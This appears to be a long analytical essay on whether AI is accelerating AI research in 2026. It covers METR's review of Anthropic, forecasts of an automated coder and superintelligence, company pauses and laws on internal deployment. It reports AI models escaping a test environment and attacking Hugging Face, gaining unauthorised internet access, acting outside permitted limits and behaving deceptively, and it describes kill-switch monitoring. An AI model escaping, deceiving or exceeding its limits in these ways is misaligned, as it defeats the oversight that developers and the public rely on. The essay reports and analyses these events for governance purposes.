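METR also concluded that AI, working fully on its own, can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Salvaggio describes an experiment that gives some idea of what AI agents still lack. Researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, a large AI conference, supplied their unpublished research questions. AI agents tackled these questions without seeing the papers, and the researchers graded the results. The agents were good at building the software for an experiment but bad at deciding which hypotheses to test and at recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again.

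Salvaggio takes this as evidence that better scores on checkable tasks won't add up to self-improvement. The study is good evidence that its agents couldn't run a research project, which fits METR's conclusion about autonomy. It is weaker evidence against the doubled pace, because people at Anthropic still choose the hypotheses and drop the ones that fail, while the AI does the part it is good at. The agents' limitation will matter more as people do less of the work.

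### Interests and self-reports

METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, for which the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio, who describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. A finding that Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, largely because of Anthropic's own product, would appeal to investors.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

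Anthropic had reasons both to emphasise and to play down its faster progress. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up was embarrassing. The company's public statement in August also gave the lower of the available readings. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to impress investors, it could have let METR publish more of the evidence. Anthropic's control over what everyone else could see is more worrying than the possibility that it bought METR's conclusions. Midway through the examination, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

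Self-reports are weaker evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found serious faults in its staff survey: too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and framing that could sway the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The October emoji polls are no better, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

Cotra observes that her tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speed-up that staff report. I put little weight on this agreement because reasonable changes to her assumptions could have matched a poll result of threefold or thirtyfold. A poll in which staff reported no speed-up would have been more informative.

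### One company

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the industry's frontier advances less.

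Besides testing METR's number, comparing companies could help show whether AI tools caused the acceleration. Leading developers had tools of roughly similar strength at roughly the same time, so if the tools were the cause, all of the companies should have accelerated within a few months of each other. A new training method would instead speed up each company when that company adopted it. The accelerations at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 look more like the effect of a new training method. A further acceleration in 2026 in internal records from OpenAI and Google would be much better evidence for the feedback loop than another eleven weeks of data from Anthropic.

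## Forecasts and surveys of researchers

Until other companies let outsiders compare their records with Anthropic's, anyone who wants a date for the final year has to rely on forecasts. A forecast combines existing evidence, so it adds something only if the forecaster has more evidence than others or weighs it better. The methods and past accuracy of the researchers and modellers therefore matter.

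### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, often because of limits on compute or data.

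The main split was between companies and universities. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas. Company staff said they had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out false. But academics who believe research will be automated also tend to leave for AI companies, and a participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviews therefore can't show whether company researchers hold their views because of what they learned at work or because people who already held those views chose to work there.

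Some participants named signs they would watch for, such as AI completing 40-hour tasks. One company researcher guessed that this was about five doublings in task length away. By November 2026, METR had found that the best models could finish software tasks of about that length, but people at the companies still do essential parts of the research.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about deployment, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. (The paper's abstract gives 17 of 25 for internal use, which must include people whose answers are classed as mixed or unclear in the detailed count.) Those who expected internal use mostly mentioned competitors and scarce compute. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million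 in salaries. The most common argument for public release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Another participant expected companies to keep the full model and sell weaker ones, and Anthropic has since done something similar by making the public Claude Fable 5 worse at developing frontier language models.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants into them for the main counts. The study is a good source of reasons for and against an intelligence explosion, but its percentages are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

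### Three ways to get a date

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates using a simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which AI does a growing share of AI research. The difficulty is deciding how capable AI has to be to count as an automated coder, the first milestone. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three methods to decide this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The oldest method is to pick the time horizon that an automated coder would need and extend METR's trend until AI reaches it. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of this horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The date also depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last.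 *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* notes that the one input controlling this can move the forecast date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

In another method, the forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an automated coder, then estimate when revenue will reach that level. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August. A tenfold error in the guess would therefore shift the date by about a year.

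Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In the simplest version,

months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for D. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

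| Changed estimate | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the higher result of METR's follow-up trial | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the lower result of that trial | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An automated coder provides an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

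The biggest difference comes from how much AI helps engineers today, which should be the easiest of the three to measure. Anthropic's survey probably overstates it and METR's trial probably understates it, and the resulting dates differ by more than two and a half years.

The full model gives somewhat earlier dates, because it lets AI speed up its own improvement. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and became a little more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, which is some protection against wishful modelling. But one person chose all of them, already knowing roughly when he expected the milestone, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its authors may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. His two co-authors had the same methods and evidence and ended up with much later dates:

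| August forecast for an automated coder | 10% chance by | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Part of the gap comes from adjustments the forecasters made by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he said 2030. In August he thought his own date looked better.

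Halstead adjusted the modelled time between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, a period that would probably include the final year. In a quarter of his simulated runs he set a minimum of six months, in case research has sequential steps that the model leaves out. In three quarters of the runs he set a maximum of ten, five or two years, because the model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. These corrections are sensible, but they make his forecast for this period partly a judgement about what the model leaves out.

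### The November revision

In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, the next milestone, before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The change was especially large for Lifland, whose August median for the earlier and easier milestone was 2030.

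METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the revision. The group worked out what it implied in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each capability-index point | July or December 2027 |
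| Extend employees' estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

In a toy model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. That condition is the main point in dispute, so the model can't show whether the explosion will happen.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees exaggerate, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. But most of the simple extrapolations could be too late, because they ignore further acceleration as AI takes over more research.

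The last row in the table is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Such runs were rare even with Kokotajlo's inputs, so the February date is based on few of them. If something happens that a model gave such low odds, the model may well be wrong, and selecting its fastest runs doesn't correct it. The dates moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

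The figure of 1.7 could also be too high. If Anthropic's pace were at the low end of METR's range and the same share were due to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear.

These dates also leave out the possibility that companies or governments decide to slow down. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasts from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, which gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, combined the panel's forecasts with the AI Futures Project's and got medians seven to nine months later, a large change for a forecast of something about a year away. The adjustment could be too small or too large, because he assumed that a slowdown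 is equally likely whether AI arrives soon or late. Panel members who expected AI soonest tended to give lower odds of even a month's delay by government order.

### Individual forecasters

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that economic growth would give early warning of powerful AI, but in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel in November, he said that AI could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is a warning about a risk and shouldn't be read as his median forecast. *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026) gives his probability of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 as 30%.

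In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes to slow AI progress. He expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and dramatically speed it up.

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. That is a little harsh, because outsiders had good reason to discount what the companies said about themselves, and METR's report gave them partial confirmation from outside the companies.

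In *Cold Takes*, Dean Valentine gives a 20% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 but thinks it will probably arrive within three years. He had planned to cite Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, as someone who disagreed, until he found that Erdil now seems to agree. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Erdil's median estimate was that AI could automate 99% of remote jobs in 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. If Valentine has understood him correctly, Erdil has shortened his estimate by decades in three years.

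Valentine rejects the idea that people who take these forecasts seriously will "discredit" their field if no such AI arrives by the end of 2027. He links to Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, for this idea. Whether a miss should discredit the field depends on what they forecast, since someone who gave such AI a 20% or 30% chance of arriving by then would hardly have been wrong.

Tadepalli gives the most detailed argument against superintelligence in 2027. He doubts both the step from AI research to everything else and the staff estimates of AI speedup behind many of the forecasts. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using frontier AI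 instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

Asking people what they would give up measures uplift better than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them consider a trade. But OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 excludes whatever that model already contributed. The total uplift is therefore larger than 1.3, though it would have to be much larger to match the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's polls.

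Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in late 2026, although he and many others had assumed that its internal models were weaker. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how good its internal models were, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

### How forecasts have done so far

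Most forecasts of AI capabilities since early 2025 have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

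Todd forecast faster progress than most, but AI still far exceeded some of his predictions. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

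The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. More than a thousand published AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but it happened in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He blames two mistakes for his forecasts of progress being too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress, though a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He has since corrected both mistakes, so they don't imply that his next forecast will be too slow.

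Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate than those about benchmarks. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast that the frontier companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even be too high. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for the missed benchmark forecasts by moving every date earlier. The record supports doing so for AI's performance on tests with clear answers, but much less for its effects on the world.

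Forecasters who expected the fastest progress have both overestimated and underestimated it. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. That month, he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In August 2026, one of Kokotajlo's inputs was Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. That estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's November findings unless the productivity gain grew quickly in between.

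Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports another forecast that underestimated AI progress. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it seems to be about 20 times as long.

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic originally expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been too bullish and the real-world effects were smaller than he expected. In November he edited the post again and moved the median back to around the end of 2027.

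Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was working on *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. At the start of 2026 he didn't expect even an automated coder until late 2029. He brought that forward to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

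Good forecasts should move unpredictably in both directions, because a forecaster who could predict which way the next revision would go should already have made it. Tadepalli calls people's recent revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", but Jurkovic, at least, had lengthened his forecast earlier in the same year when the evidence pointed that way.

The size of the revisions is more worrying. Jurkovic's median moved by two years in nine months, when the event was supposed to be only one to four years away. A government can conclude from forecasts that move this much that an intelligence explosion in the next few years is a serious possibility, but not whether 2027 would be the final year before it or another year of rapid progress.

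### Who gets asked and who gets quoted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports very different results from Todd's. By September it had settled five of the 11 high-profile public predictions it tracks, and four were wrong, including predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

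Both scorecards can be right because they score different people. Todd mostly scored panels that answered set questions, while the Ledger collects famous predictions, and bold predictions become famous more easily than cautious ones. The two also treat lateness differently. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd found that company leaders did pretty well if one allowed six to 18 months for what they expected in six months.

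The deadline for Anthropic's prominent prediction of AGI by early 2027 is near. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but explains why it is unlikely to come true. METR's finding about what AI still can't do alone at Anthropic suggests that Redwood Research will be right, but by a smaller margin than many people would have guessed.

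Online discussion also has a selection problem. Valentine complains that people on forums like LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, share any unusual view they can plausibly argue and keep quiet when they agree. Readers therefore see more disagreement than exists among the best-informed participants. They could also misjudge the average forecast, since a post predicting superintelligence next year gets more attention than one predicting it in 2035.

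Panels of superforecasters avoid some of this because their members qualify through their record on other subjects, but so far they have done worse on AI than the experts have. The people with the best information work at the companies, where believers are over-represented and many employees own shares. No group is at once well informed, disinterested and representative. Readers can still check whether the forecasts of people with different biases are moving in the same direction, and in late 2026 several of them were.

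### A test for 2028

In June 2025, Valentine (2025) argued in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation "feels basically like it does today". He expected people to have pushed their predicted dates back a little by then and to still be saying that AGI was just around the corner. He compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

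Stating the test early was useful because a failed forecast is easy to explain away afterwards. But he admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely, and the vagueness is already a problem. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so late 2026 doesn't feel much like June 2025, yet someone could still say in 2028 that AI is impressive and the explosion is a year away.

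A better way to check whether the singularity only seems to be getting closer is to see whether the predicted date keeps receding. Kokotajlo's hasn't, on the whole. In 2023 he expected AI to be able to automate nearly all remote work in about four years, or around 2027. In 2025 he moved his dates later, but by November 2026 he again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones differ, but the predicted wait has shrunk from about four years to about one.

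Even a precise prediction would not settle much if the predicted event didn't happen. Christiano gives top-expert-dominating AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, that favours the sceptic's forecast over Christiano's by only 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. Against the AI Futures Project's highest estimate, 65%, it favours the sceptic's by about 2.7 to 1. If it does arrive, that favours Christiano's forecast over the sceptic's by 6 to 1.

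## Who controls deployment while progress accelerates

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Whether anyone slows it depends on who can decide to train, use or release a model. In 2026 the leaders of a few AI companies made nearly all these decisions, and governments usually heard about them afterwards.

### Why internal use matters most

A new model can start speeding up AI research as soon as the company that built it gives its own researchers access. Use within the company, called internal deployment, comes before any release and can continue without one.

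A rule that applies only to releases therefore does not slow the feedback loop, and might even speed it up. If a government took three months to approve each release, the company would have the model to itself during that time and would not have to share the chips that run it with customers.

A check at release could also come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A model with goals its makers didn't intend could also corrupt the successors it helps to build, and this could happen several models before the one the company wants to release.

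### How far ahead the internal models are

The best public evidence on the current gap between internal use and public release comes from OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI was testing the model internally by early August 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026). The public had it by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned its launch. OpenAI therefore had Astra about a month before the public did, and perhaps longer, because in July it was already running an unreleased model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol.

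One to three months seems a fair guess for how long OpenAI holds back its main models. The company released GPT-5.6 by July, GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With releases this frequent, OpenAI probably isn't holding back its best model for the six months that OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Research models that OpenAI never intends to sell could be further ahead of the released ones.

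If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a one-month lead makes the internal model's time horizon about 20% longer than the released model's, and a three-month lead makes it about 80% longer. These gaps are modest, but if progress were ten times faster than before, a three-month lead would hide progress that used to take two and a half years.

Dates also don't show how heavily a company can use its own models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the compute companies use to run their own AI is roughly 10,000 times what members of the public use. That is a loose figure, but even with identical models, a company could set thousands of agents to work on a problem while a customer pays for one.

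### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a rule about the acceleration itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
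2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, given METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress has doubled.

METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold applies to an earlier date. Its November review of the company's August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

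Anthropic's wording shows how much discretion a company has near such a threshold. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below two, but Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version. It thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

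No available measurement could settle whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and the comparison period is also disputable. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, whereas METR used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster than that trend for part of those months, its rate could have doubled by METR's measure but not by its own.

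The review also came late. METR published it 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months.

Another difficulty is that outside reviewers can't draw on public experience of a model that only the company's staff can use. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was reassured partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn.

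### What happens when a company crosses its own line

Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and that critics cited this decision in a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could be less safe.

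Anthropic takes the same position in its S-1 filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He describes recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and says that, according to the filing, Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

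Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would not stop the others. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A company that paused for longer than that might achieve little. This is a weaker argument against a pause of two or three weeks to fix a specific fault. Anthropic could also afford a short pause, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion.

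Outside shareholders will have little say at Anthropic. According to reporting quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body. This arrangement protects the company from investors who want it to go faster, but it also means that the seven co-founders could decide whether to let AI run most of Anthropic's research in the final year before a singularity.

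In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will move the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the judgement of a company's leaders matters more than the threshold in its policy, and outsiders can learn less from the policy about what the company will do.

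### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's rules leave decisions about safeguards to its own leadership. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Most of the safeguards apply when OpenAI deploys a model. But if a model reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", the company must also limit the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

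OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the first pause. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already paused some testing of Astra, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

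The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. If OpenAI was progressing at twice its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, it gave up about three weeks of progress at the old pace, minus whatever its researchers could still do without training runs. At ten times the old pace, it would have given up nearly four months. A pause of the same length therefore sacrifices more progress as research accelerates, which is also when the reasons for pausing get stronger.

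The real cost in September may have been lower than that. Nine days before the second pause, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of chips that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips that aren't training models can serve customers if a company can switch them over quickly. A company with spare chips would gain less from pausing.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new flagship model.

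That was a small sacrifice for catching a model that was more deceptive and worse at staying within its instructions. But researchers can still use a model that is withheld from customers. A model too unreliable to sell can still be useful for writing experiments, and the temptation to keep using it would be strong in a year when progress was accelerating.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

Since the pauses, OpenAI has added controls that apply before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

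OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output, including jobs that generate training data. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin once the decision is made, but noticing a problem and agreeing to act can take much longer. In 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside their permitted limits, and the companies sometimes took months to disclose it. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of such incidents by late September, most with no known real-world harm. With that many incidents, deciding which ones justify stopping a training run is probably harder than stopping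 the run.

During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The standard would be hard to meet in a year when new models might arrive every few weeks, since engineers would have to finish the argument about one model before the next made it obsolete.

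### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers internal use. The largest developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

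The definitions are narrow, however. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they report on a model to the EU's AI Office when they put it on the European market, so their obligations for a research model they never sell are much less clear.

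In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how American and European rules treat internal deployment and found three weaknesses. Some definitions leave it unclear whether the rules cover internal systems. Companies assess models at fixed points, although internal systems keep changing. Regulators can't see these systems and depend on the companies for information about them.

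Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or doesn't specify what companies should report. Under California's law, a company could describe the risk as low in its quarterly summaries without mentioning that its progress had doubled in speed or that AI now led a quarter of its research.

Companies can voluntarily do more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. The rule about Critical models during development, which mattered in August, comes from OpenAI's own framework, which the company can rewrite without a legislature's approval.

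### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The American government's main agreement with the companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

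Four months from signature to standards is quick for regulation. Auditors inside the companies could also learn about internal models before release, which no release rule achieves. How much they help will depend on whether they can report their findings to the government and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

Congress is further behind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

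Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement alone doesn't cover research use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to controlling an intelligence explosion. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

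The table compares these lead times with the progress a company would make in the meantime, if its pace stayed constant.

| Step | Time it takes | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between California's internal-risk summaries | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| METR's review of the July models | Nearly 4 months | 7 months | 3 years |
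| White House Accord, from signature to minimum standards | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| RAISE Act, from signature to taking effect | 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |
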